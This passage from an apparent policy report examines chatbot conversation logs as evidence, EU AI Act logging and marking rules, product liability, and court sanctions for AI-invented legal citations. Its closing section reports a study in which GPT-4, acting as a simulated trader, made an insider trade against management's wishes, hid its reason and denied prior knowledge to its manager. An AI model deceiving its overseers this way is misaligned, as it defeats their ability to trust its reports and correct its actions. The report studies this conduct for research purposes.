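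Finding copied text is much easier than finding false text. The Times can supply its articles, and software can look for matching words, but nobody has a list of all the false sentences that ChatGPT might have written. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the plaintiffs wanted to study how often ChatGPT invented material and attributed it to the news outlet. Falsehoods of this type are unusually easy to check because a newspaper knows what it has published.

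A random sample would work well for estimating how often such errors occur, but poorly for finding individual cases. If ChatGPT wrongly attributed something to the Times in one conversation out of 100,000, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 14%. If the full archive held 20 billion conversations, the sample would miss about 199,800 other examples. A regulator could base a fine on the estimated rate, but a person whose client had read a false accusation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that conversation in the sample.

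The plaintiffs asked for the logs in May 2024, and Stein ruled in their favor 20 months later. Several large law firms were involved. A customer with an $800 complaint could not have sustained litigation of that length and scale.

### Users' words as evidence against them

Logs kept to hold a chatbot to account can also be used against its users. Prosecutors cited Jonathan Rinderknecht's questions to ChatGPT in an arson case. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes two other cases. In one, investigators linked a teenager to a vandalism spree through messages in which he told ChatGPT that he had been smashing car windscreens.

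In February 2026, a federal court in New York went further in *United States v. Heppner*, rejecting a criminal defendant's claim that his prompts to an AI system, which included information from his lawyer, were protected from prosecutors. He had invoked *attorney-client privilege*, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and *work-product* protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) gives the court's three reasons for rejecting both. The chats were not communications with his lawyer, the lawyer had not directed him to write them, and they were not confidential, since Anthropic's terms let it disclose user data to third parties, including government regulators.

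The law firm Katten considers the first two reasons ordinary law but finds the third more troubling, because it suggests that conversations with an AI system have less protection than other electronic communications. Lawyers have had more success in protecting their prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a district judge held that prompts a lawyer had written to test ChatGPT reflected the lawyer's thinking and were work product. The plaintiffs still lost that protection for the prompts they had relied on in their complaint.

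This exposure could make false statements harder to police. Someone misled by a chatbot about immigration law has to reveal their immigration status to prove it, and someone misled about a drug interaction has to reveal what they were taking. Some will prefer to say nothing, and others will delete their history as soon as they hear of a case like Heppner's, which removes the chatbot's answers as well as their own questions.

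### Who can obtain a log

The provider has the easiest access to conversation logs. OpenAI defended itself with its own copy of the exchange about Walters, and needed nobody's permission to look at it. Users can normally read and export their account history. Katten warns that this probably puts the history within their "control" under American procedure, so they may also have to preserve it for an opponent. A customer who uses a chat window on a company's website often has no history to export, which is why Jake Moffatt's screenshot mattered so much.

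Police and prosecutors can use subpoenas and warrants to obtain chat logs, and parties to a civil case can use discovery. Someone like Robby Starbuck, who appears in other people's conversations, is in the weakest position because he cannot log in to their accounts and may not know that the conversations exist. European data-protection law gives people a right to a copy of personal data about them, which could in principle include a chatbot's statements. But if a provider stores its logs as OpenAI describes, answering a request for everything its chatbot has written about one person would require decompressing everyone else's conversations.

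When a chatbot user dies, the conversation logs may be the only evidence of what the chatbot wrote, because nobody else read it. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* found their son's conversations on his phone, but a family without the passcode depends on the provider or a court. Most American states have adopted a model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, under which an executor can obtain the contents of a dead person's electronic communications if that person consented or a court orders it. Executors can get other digital files more easily, and it is unclear which rule covers chatbot conversations. Providers could avoid some disputes by asking users in advance who should have their history. An automatic right of access for relatives would be unwise, since people confide in chatbots about their families.

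### Erasure and storage limits

Wang's order applied despite the "numerous privacy laws and regulations" that OpenAI had invoked. The most demanding of these is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and it gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances. It makes an exception for data that an organisation needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

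That exception probably covers a conversation that is already in dispute, but it is much harder to apply to billions of conversations that a provider wants to keep in case someone complains about one of them. A legal duty to keep records would be a better justification, but the GDPR recognises only duties under EU or member-state law for this purpose, so an American court order does not suffice. European rules that require logs for certain AI systems can create such a duty where they apply. The October agreement avoided the conflict by excluding European data, which meant that any evidence of falsehoods in those deleted conversations could be lost.

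Erasure can also hurt the person it is supposed to protect. A man who discovers that a chatbot has called him a criminal will want the provider to delete the statement, but if it deletes every copy, he loses his proof. If he needs the data for a legal claim, Article 18 of the GDPR lets him ask the provider to *restrict* them instead, which means keeping them but not otherwise using them.

### Conversations the provider cannot review

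Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor responses. OpenAI said in 2025 that the preservation order did not affect these customers, because there was nothing to preserve. Willison thought the order would put OpenAI at a serious competitive disadvantage, because paying customers could move to providers whose retention promises no court had overridden. Heavy logging requirements on one company may therefore lead customers to take their most sensitive conversations to companies that log less.

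Encrypted assistants prevent review in a different way. With ordinary encryption, a message is protected in transit, and the provider decrypts it so that the model can process it. An encrypted assistant decrypts it only inside a trusted execution environment, which the machine's owner cannot see into. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, works broadly like this and is designed to discard each request after answering it. Software inside the environment could still check an answer for errors before sending it. But employees could not retrieve the exchange later to investigate a complaint, and a court order to the provider would produce nothing useful.

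The gap in the evidence is smaller when a business offers the model to the public. An airline, for example, can have a zero-retention contract with its model provider and still log every answer its own chatbot gives passengers. More evidence is lost when a private person uses an encrypted assistant directly, because then only the user can have a copy.

### Designs that keep or reveal less

Between recording everything and recording nothing there are several compromises, and they lose different falsehoods:

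| Design | Who can read the conversation | Falsehoods that remain discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Provider, for a limited time | Those that someone reports before deletion |
| Storage on the user's device | User | Those that the user notices and is willing to reveal |
| Automated checking | Reviewers, for flagged passages only | Those that conflict with something the checker knows |
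| Aggregate analysis | Nobody outside the automated system | Frequent errors, as patterns |
| Third-party custody | Custodian or court, after a valid request | Any recorded falsehood that someone reports |

The more slowly people notice errors, the more disputed answers a short retention period will delete before anyone objects. Suppose that people who notice a falsehood take 90 days on average, with the same chance of noticing each day. The share who notice within w days is then 1 − e^(−w/90), which is 28% for a 30-day log and 86% for a 180-day one. The 90-day average is hypothetical, but long delays do occur. Moffatt sent Air Canada his screenshot about three months after the chat, and the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. A provider could reduce the loss by letting anyone click once to keep a disputed conversation past its normal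 deletion date.

Storing conversations on the user's device would have been enough for Moffatt, but not for people like Walters, who depend on the user to come forward. Devices also get lost, and this kind of storage doesn't protect the user from the police, who can seize a phone with a warrant. The signed transcripts that Xing and colleagues designed would suit this arrangement, because the user could prove that their copy was genuine even after the provider deleted its own.

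OpenAI proposed a form of automated checking in October 2025. To apply it to falsehoods, a provider would have to compare outputs with something other than the Times's articles, such as an encyclopaedia, a court register or a shop's refund policy. The checker could then catch an invented statute or a wrong refund period, but it would probably miss a false accusation against a private person if there were no public record to check it against. Each false alarm would also send an innocent passage, perhaps a very personal one, to a human reader.

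Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, is the best-known tool for aggregate analysis. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, gives each group a title and description, and drops groups that represent too few users. Analysts can see the groups and how common they are without opening the conversations. If thousands of customers asked an airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, those conversations would appear as a group. Clio was not built to judge whether the answers were right, so someone would have to add a fact-checking step. A one-off false claim about one person would not appear, because the size threshold is meant to hide rare and specific conversations.

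With third-party custody, the provider would send encrypted logs to an independent body that releases a conversation only on agreed conditions. The provider and the custodian could each hold part of the key, so neither could read the logs alone. A custodian has less reason than the provider to delete or overlook an awkward conversation, which addresses a recurring suspicion in the OpenAI litigation. Custody would not reduce the amount stored, however, and a single archive covering several providers would attract hackers and governments.

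Deleting logs after a short period, but preserving the relevant ones when someone complains, seems to lose the least evidence for the privacy it gains, at least for falsehoods that somebody notices. This approach needs no new institution and fits European limits on data storage better than keeping everything. It would not help people who discover the harm after the logs are deleted, or who never learn that a chatbot mentioned them.

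### A legal privilege for AI conversations

In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the preservation order by arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. American courts generally cannot force a client or patient to reveal such conversations. Malkin notes that these traditional privileges do not extend to chatbots and that many users probably don't know this.

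One argument for a new privilege covering chatbot conversations is that people already ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and criminal charges, often because they cannot afford a professional. Under current law, a poor defendant's questions to a chatbot can be used as evidence, even though a rich defendant could ask a lawyer the same questions in confidence. Lawyer-client privilege exists because clients who fear disclosure leave out facts and get worse advice. Chatbots will also give worse answers if users leave out facts, so privilege might reduce the number of false answers.

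One objection to a legal privilege for chatbot conversations is that existing privileges cover relationships with people who owe duties to their clients and can lose their licences. A chatbot has no licence, and its provider may reserve the right to share users' conversations. Because the same service also writes recipes and computer code, a court would have to decide which conversations resembled legal or medical advice. The privilege would also deprive prosecutors of evidence of intent in serious cases. Finally, a company that argues for its users' secrecy is less credible when it has such a strong interest in keeping its own logs out of court.

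The privilege's effect on accountability would depend on who held it. A provider that held it could withhold evidence of its own system's falsehoods, which would be indefensible. If the user held it, someone in Moffatt's position could waive it and sue. But Fred Riehl, the journalist who was using ChatGPT, could have refused to release the conversation about Walters, leaving Walters without a transcript.

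Courts could avoid most of these problems with a narrower rule that allows logs as evidence of what an AI system stated but bars prosecutors and opposing parties from using the user's own words against the user. Similar rules already protect witnesses whom courts compel to testify. Someone misled about immigration law could then complain without giving the government evidence it could use to deport them. The rule would need an exception where the user's conduct is at issue, for example when a user deliberately tricks a chatbot into producing a libel and then publishes it.

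## European rules on keeping and disclosing AI records

A provider that stores conversations in Europe needs a lawful reason to keep them. The EU's AI Act provides one for some AI systems by requiring automatic logs, but this requirement does not cover most chatbots. A separate directive on defective products will let courts order companies to hand over records as evidence, but it does not provide compensation for most of the harm that false statements cause.

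The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of the Act's duties but did not change the wording of the logging articles.

### Which systems must keep logs

Only high-risk AI systems have to keep logs. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, and according to National Law Review they include employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. A system can also be high-risk because it performs a safety function in a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device.

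Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Answering questions about loans does not make a general chatbot high-risk if its provider does not offer it for deciding who gets a loan. *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, points out that high-risk status applies to only a subset of AI uses.

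A company that uses a general chatbot to score loan applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the logging duty. The chatbot's original provider must then give the company documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough to specify this, which would leave the company responsible for a model it knows little about.

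The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines providers to include organisations that have an AI system developed and put it into service under their own name, so an airline that commissions a chatbot for its website may be both a provider and a deployer. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, who described the agent as a social experiment, might therefore have had no duties as a deployer.

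### Events, not necessarily words

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after release, and check how it is operating.

The article does not mention prompts or answers. A log could record that session 8831 used version 4.2 of a model at 14:02 on 3 March, that the answer took 1.9 seconds, and that no safety filter intervened. An investigator could use this log to identify which version was running, but not to find out what answer the customer received.

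The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for a face in a crowd. These must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Because the legislators listed the required contents for these systems, it is harder to argue that the general rule implies a duty to keep full transcripts.

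Article 12 can arguably be read more broadly. It requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and if that purpose is to give people explanations or advice, a log that omits them would provide little traceability. According to a technical guide from aai-institute, the Act does not specify exactly which data to record. Technical standards could settle the question, but the EU gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

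### Who keeps the logs, and who can read them

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change the period. Banks keep their logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

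Six months would be long enough for most people in the earlier hypothetical example to notice a falsehood, but the log would help them only if it contained the disputed words.

Authorities that enforce the Act can demand the logs. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. A person misled by the system has no right under these articles to read the log. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, that person may complain to the authority and obtain an explanation of an individual decision based on an Annex III system. An explanation of why a bank refused a loan could be more useful than an event log, although the bank itself writes the explanation.

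### Telling users about AI and marking its output

Article 50 covers far more systems than Article 12, including ordinary chatbots. Its first paragraph, as given on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act* page, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The user does not learn which model or instructions are behind the system.

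Providers must also put machine-readable marks, such as watermarks in text, on generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that they are artificial. The marks do not have to identify the provider, the model version or the customer account, so a company could comply with a mark that does very little to help trace a false statement.

Deployers that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception makes sense for accountability, because readers who aren't told that AI wrote the text should still be able to hold a publisher responsible. But an article with invented quotations, like the one in Ars Technica, could appear without a label if an editor had approved it.

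The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small firms.

In June, the European Commission released the final version of a code of practice on marking that companies can follow (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, and Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission must assess whether the code is adequate, and may impose common rules if it is not. It also published non-binding guidance, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty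 began.

The main dates are:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking output, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking output, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Logging, for Annex III uses such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
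| Full compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Outside the public sector, a high-risk system that is on the market before the logging rules start to apply can stay exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank that launches a credit system in November 2027 may never have to log it under the Act if it makes no significant design changes. Companies that update their software often will probably lose the exemption before long, but they would first have to recognise that a change was significant.

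### Suing over defective software

The AI Act allows authorities to fine companies, but the fines do not go to the person who was misled. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with compensation. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products and states that software is a product, whether a company sells it or gives it away. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

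Under the directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to show that the company was careless, something Mark Walters failed to prove against OpenAI. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Companies cannot limit this liability by contract. A warning on the screen could still affect the result, because courts must consider how a company presents and labels its product when deciding what safety people could expect.

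The claimant can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. If a small company builds a health chatbot on another firm's model, and a defect in the model makes the chatbot defective, the model's developer could be liable too. This would help the claimant if the small company cannot pay.

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, according to a correction published in May. The old law still applies to earlier products. If a chatbot launched in 2025 and has changed its model several times since, a court may have to decide whether a later version counts as a new product. Records of model versions could therefore determine which law applies.

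Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. Claimants will sue under those laws, but the directive allows little variation between them. One exception is that countries may restrict or remove the defence for companies that could not have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

### When a company withholds evidence

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present technical material in a form people can understand. For a chatbot, the order might cover the disputed conversation, the system prompt and test results for the model version.

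If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption, and the claimant still has to prove the damage. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules raise the chance that a known falsehood leads to a finding against the defendant.

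A defendant that shows a need for evidence can also ask for disclosure of the claimant's records, so a person who sues over one answer may have to reveal the rest of the chat.

The rule applies only to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it does not cover logs that a provider has deleted on an ordinary schedule. *Acting with AI* would treat inadequate logging itself as evidence of a defect, but the directive does not. A claimant might argue that a high-risk system without the required logs breaches a mandatory safety requirement, which is another ground for presuming a defect. That argument would succeed only if the logging rule is meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

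Logs may also be deleted before the deadline to sue has passed. An injured person has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Logs must be kept for at least six months, counted from an event that the person may not yet know about.

### Which harms the directive covers

The European Union's directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A claimant can recover financial losses that result from this damage, but not a financial loss on its own. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, because the directive covers only damage suffered by individuals.

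Assuming that the claimant can prove a defect and a causal link, the rules would apply to some typical falsehoods as follows:

| False statement | Harm | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Two medicines are safe to take together | Injury, treatment costs and lost wages | Yes |
| A command will safely free up disk space | Destroyed family photographs | Yes |
| A passenger can claim a reduced fare after travelling | Price difference | No, because the loss is purely financial |
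| A named man embezzled money | Damaged reputation and lost clients | No |
| The same accusation, followed by a diagnosed depression | Treatment costs and earnings lost through the illness | Possibly |
| A publishing house runs a scam | Lost business | No, because the victim is a company |

These limits reflect product law's main purpose of protecting people from unsafe things. The directive leaves other national claims in place, including the kind the Munich publisher brought against Google, but its rules on disclosure and presumptions do not apply to them.

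In September 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of those claims. It dealt with fault-based lawsuits under national law and could have covered any loss that national law compensates. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, though not about a general chatbot, and in some circumstances could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

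### A wrong answer from a credit system

Suppose that in March 2028 a woman applies for a €12,000 loan through a bank's new AI assistant, which assesses her creditworthiness and explains the result. It tells her that she failed to repay a debt in 2025, which is untrue, and that she therefore qualifies for a rate of 14% instead of 8%. She borrows the money for three years and pays about €1,230 more in interest than she should have.

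The assistant is a high-risk system because it evaluates creditworthiness. The bank must keep the assistant's event log for at least six months, and probably longer under financial rules. The log should help show which version was running, and perhaps where the false debt came from, but it might not contain the sentence she read. If she saved a copy, she may have a better record of the statement than the bank.

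She could ask the bank to explain the decision, request her personal data and complain to the financial supervisor. The supervisor could fine the bank if it had failed to keep logs or breached another duty, such as the requirement that high-risk systems be appropriately accurate. A single wrong answer may not prove a breach.

She could not recover her €1,230 under the product liability directive, because her loss is purely financial. She would have to rely on contract, consumer or data-protection law. The records might still be useful in such a claim, but the directive's presumption against a defendant who withholds evidence would not apply.

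If the assistant only described the bank's loans, without assessing her, it would probably not be a high-risk system. The Act would then not require the bank to log the conversation, even if the assistant gave her a wrong interest rate.

### A false accusation by a general chatbot

Suppose a general chatbot tells a prospective patient that a physiotherapist was convicted of assault, but it has made up the conviction. The patient repeats the claim to her friends, and the physiotherapist loses €20,000 in bookings.

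The chatbot is not a high-risk system, so Article 12 does not require a log. The patient knew she was talking to an AI system, as Article 50 requires, but this did not help the physiotherapist. If the patient copied the accusation into an email, the mark in the text might show that AI had generated it, but not that it was false.

The European AI Office, part of the Commission, is the body most likely to obtain the provider's records. The Omnibus gave it exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations and order the company to keep data. Companies that defy certain orders may have to pay up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay.

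The power to order retention resembles the New York court's order to preserve ChatGPT conversations, but has a narrower purpose. The AI Office can use it to check compliance with the AI Act, which does not prohibit false accusations against private persons. The Office may use information it collects through these powers only for the purposes of the Act. If it ordered the provider to keep a sample of conversations to check their marks, the physiotherapist could not get the one about him simply by asking.

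He could not get compensation for his lost bookings under the product liability directive. If he were diagnosed with depression, he could try to claim for the illness and ask the court to order disclosure of the conversation, but he would first have to show that his claim was plausible. Courts have not yet decided whether the safety people can expect from a chatbot includes protection from false claims it makes up about them. A claim under national law for damage to his reputation would be more straightforward, provided the patient had kept a copy of the conversation or was willing to testify.

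### Too narrow or too expensive

The two examples support the criticism that the rules are too narrow. The rules require the most detailed records from biometric systems but no log of the conversations that might contain an accusation or a wrong refund rule. Axel Voss, who was steering the AI Liability Directive through the European Parliament, objected that withdrawing it left legal uncertainty that would benefit large technology companies.

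Privacy is a good reason not to extend Article 12 to every chatbot, because a duty to keep everyone's conversations would create the problems that arose in the OpenAI litigation. It does not justify excluding financial and reputational harm from the disclosure rules, since a court order about one disputed conversation exposes far fewer people.

Complaints about cost have had more effect on the law. In its reasons for the Omnibus, the European Union accepted that late standards and unprepared national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". It argued that keeping the original date risked significantly increasing implementation costs. The Omnibus also simplified some paperwork for smaller companies.

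Storing logs is unlikely to be a large part of that expense. If a bank's assistant handled a million exchanges a month, each with 2 kilobytes of text, six months of complete transcripts would take about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Securing the transcripts, answering requests for them and documenting the system would cost more. The cost objection is therefore stronger against the high-risk rules as a whole than against record-keeping alone.

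A duty to preserve only disputed conversations would be cheaper still, but the AI Act does not contain one for general chatbots.

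## Whether detection and penalties reduce false statements

Since 2023, judges have punished people for repeating false AI output, mostly lawyers who cited court decisions that a chatbot had made up. If penalties reduce false statements anywhere, they should do so in court filings. Filings are public, a named person signs them, and the other side has good reason to look for mistakes. Anyone with a good legal database can check within minutes whether a cited case exists, and a judge who finds a fake can impose the penalty.

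### Invented cases in court filings

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim because their subscription to a legal database was limited. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

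Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the online database *AI Hallucination Cases* in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put its total at 2,334 cases on 23 November. The database normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented, so it omits fabrications that nobody noticed.

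American federal judges usually impose these penalties under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. Rodriguez (2026) found in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that fines ranged from $250 to $7,500 in cases up to late 2025, though orders to pay the other side's legal fees were often much larger. Penalties have since risen. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that fined each lawyer $15,000 and made them pay double costs and more than $30,000 in fees.

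| Case | What the lawyer filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | At least six invented decisions, then invented copies of them | $5,000 fine and letters of explanation |
| *United States v. Cohen* (2024) | Three invented decisions | No sanction |
| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (2025) | Invented cases and quotations across four lawsuits | $85,567.75 in fees and costs |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | 16 invented quotations and five other misstatements | $2,500 fine |
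| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026) | 14 invented decisions among 60 cited, then more in later filings | Client lost by default; lawyer owes $38,877.59 in fees and costs |

The lawyer in *Cohen* avoided sanctions because federal judges in New York and neighbouring states must find bad faith before they sanction a lawyer without a request from the other side. The lawyer had assumed that a colleague found the cases, and the judge called this extreme carelessness at most. Most federal appeals courts ask only whether a reasonable lawyer would have checked. Rodriguez wants that test to apply nationwide, and would abolish the 21 days that lawyers get to withdraw a false filing when the other side asks for sanctions.

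In at least three of the five cases, the lawyers made things worse after the judge caught them. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) describes a lawyer who blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer in *Flycatcher* included another false citation in the answer to the judge's first inquiry. The newsletter Legalytics reviewed 100 recent cases from Charlotin's database and suggests that a lawyer's conduct after discovery may decide whether the matter ends in a reprimand or a suspension. This gives lawyers a strong reason to admit their mistakes, but a weaker one to check their filings beforehand if a prompt apology leads to only a light penalty.

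### Case counts without a rate

American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and then to 361 in 2026 by 10 October, according to a software vendor's count of the database in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). Rodriguez takes this growth as evidence that Rule 11 does not deter lawyers. The judges in *Fletcher*, from the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, came to a similar view. In 2024 their court considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing rules were enough of a deterrent. In February 2026 Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Willison (2025) had hoped that publicity about *Mata* would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but later called that hope naive.

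The growth doesn't prove that sanctions failed. Judging that would require knowing what share of AI-assisted filings contain a fake, and nobody seems to know. The number of AI-assisted filings has certainly grown. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one purpose at work. People without lawyers use it too. *The New Pro Se* (2026) compared complaints that they wrote themselves, without a standard form, before and after ChatGPT's release. The median was 3.98 legal citations per 1,000 words in the earlier complaints and 6.01 in the later ones that appeared to be AI-written. Detection has also improved, since judges now know what to look for and Charlotin has built an automatic citation checker.

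Suppose sanctions made people more careful, and the share of citations that are fake fell from 3% to 2%. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled and each had half as many citations again, courts would still receive twice as many fakes. (These figures are invented.)

A Columbia University study found fabricated references in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. The rate rose tenfold even though the worst offenders face penalties such as retraction. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references and estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones, of which moderators and journals caught only a fraction. A similar audit of randomly chosen court filings would give much better evidence about the effect of sanctions than a count of the people caught.

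The court figures have recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though late additions could raise it. The fall is no better evidence that sanctions work than the earlier rise was that they don't. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

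Tests of the models give him mixed support. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fake, compared with 1.23% from the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer systems may have improved again. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the latest models almost never invented an academic source. Court decisions also lag behind the technology. In *Flycatcher*, the judge ruled in February 2026 on a brief from June 2025.

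Some of the decline may be because errors have become harder to notice. Elrod observes that fakes are now often false quotations from real cases, which a search for the case name won't expose. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones, and 20% were false quotations.

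### Repeat offenders and people without lawyers

A sanction can deter the person who receives it or others who hear about it, and the case for the first effect is stronger. Garner, in *Bryan Garner on Words*, argues that a lawyer who has paid such a penalty is unlikely to skip citation-checking again. This is plausible, and lawyers deterred in this way would not appear in Charlotin's database again.

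Penalties do not always stop false citations. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York case in which a judge penalised the plaintiff and its lawyer in September 2025 and restricted their further filings. The plaintiff then filed a flurry of motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication. In April 2026, its brief opposing further sanctions again cited cases that did not exist. The case is not typical of ChatGPT use, however, because the first penalty had mainly punished other misconduct and the lawyer had let other people file papers under his name.

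Everyone else is deterred only if they think they might be caught. By the formula p × S ≥ g, a lawyer who saves $1,500 of work by not checking a brief will find checking worthwhile only if they expect at least a 30% chance of paying a $5,000 fine. Embarrassment and lost clients lower that threshold, perhaps by a lot. A lawyer who doesn't realise that the tool invents cases won't make this calculation, though few can now plausibly claim not to know.

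People without lawyers account for 60% of the American cases in the analysis that Legal Reader summarises, and most of them will never follow news about legal sanctions. Liu and colleagues point out that these litigants are often unaware that AI can invent cases and cannot use the commercial databases that would reveal the inventions. Many also have little money to lose. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges have not imposed large fines on people without lawyers. Large fines might well frighten people with valid claims away from court. A clear warning in the chatbot when someone asks for a legal citation would probably do more good than such fines.

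Courts could also check citations when a document arrives. A plain database search would find most nonexistent cases. To test whether AI could also find subtler errors, Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from real briefs. Their best system, which used GPT-5 with legal search tools, found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Judging from its overall score, only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, so a clerk would still have to review them. Checking every filing would still raise the chance of detection far more than heavier fines on the few people judges catch now.

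### Experiments on models

People check their work partly because they fear the consequences of getting it wrong. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) tested whether a language model responds to a similar threat. GPT-4 acted as a stock trader for an invented company. It received messages saying that the company was doing badly, then a tip from another trader about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had already been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but in most runs it made the trade anyway and usually hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. If the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand, it usually denied it.

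Scheurer and colleagues also varied the risk of discovery stated in the tip, and GPT-4 traded on the tip less often as that risk rose. The researchers suggested that measures that deter people might also deter models, but they compared how often the model made the trade, not how often it lied afterwards. A threat of punishment could make a trader less likely to break the rule but more likely to lie after breaking it. The lawyers in *Mata* did much the same when they filed copies of cases that did not exist.

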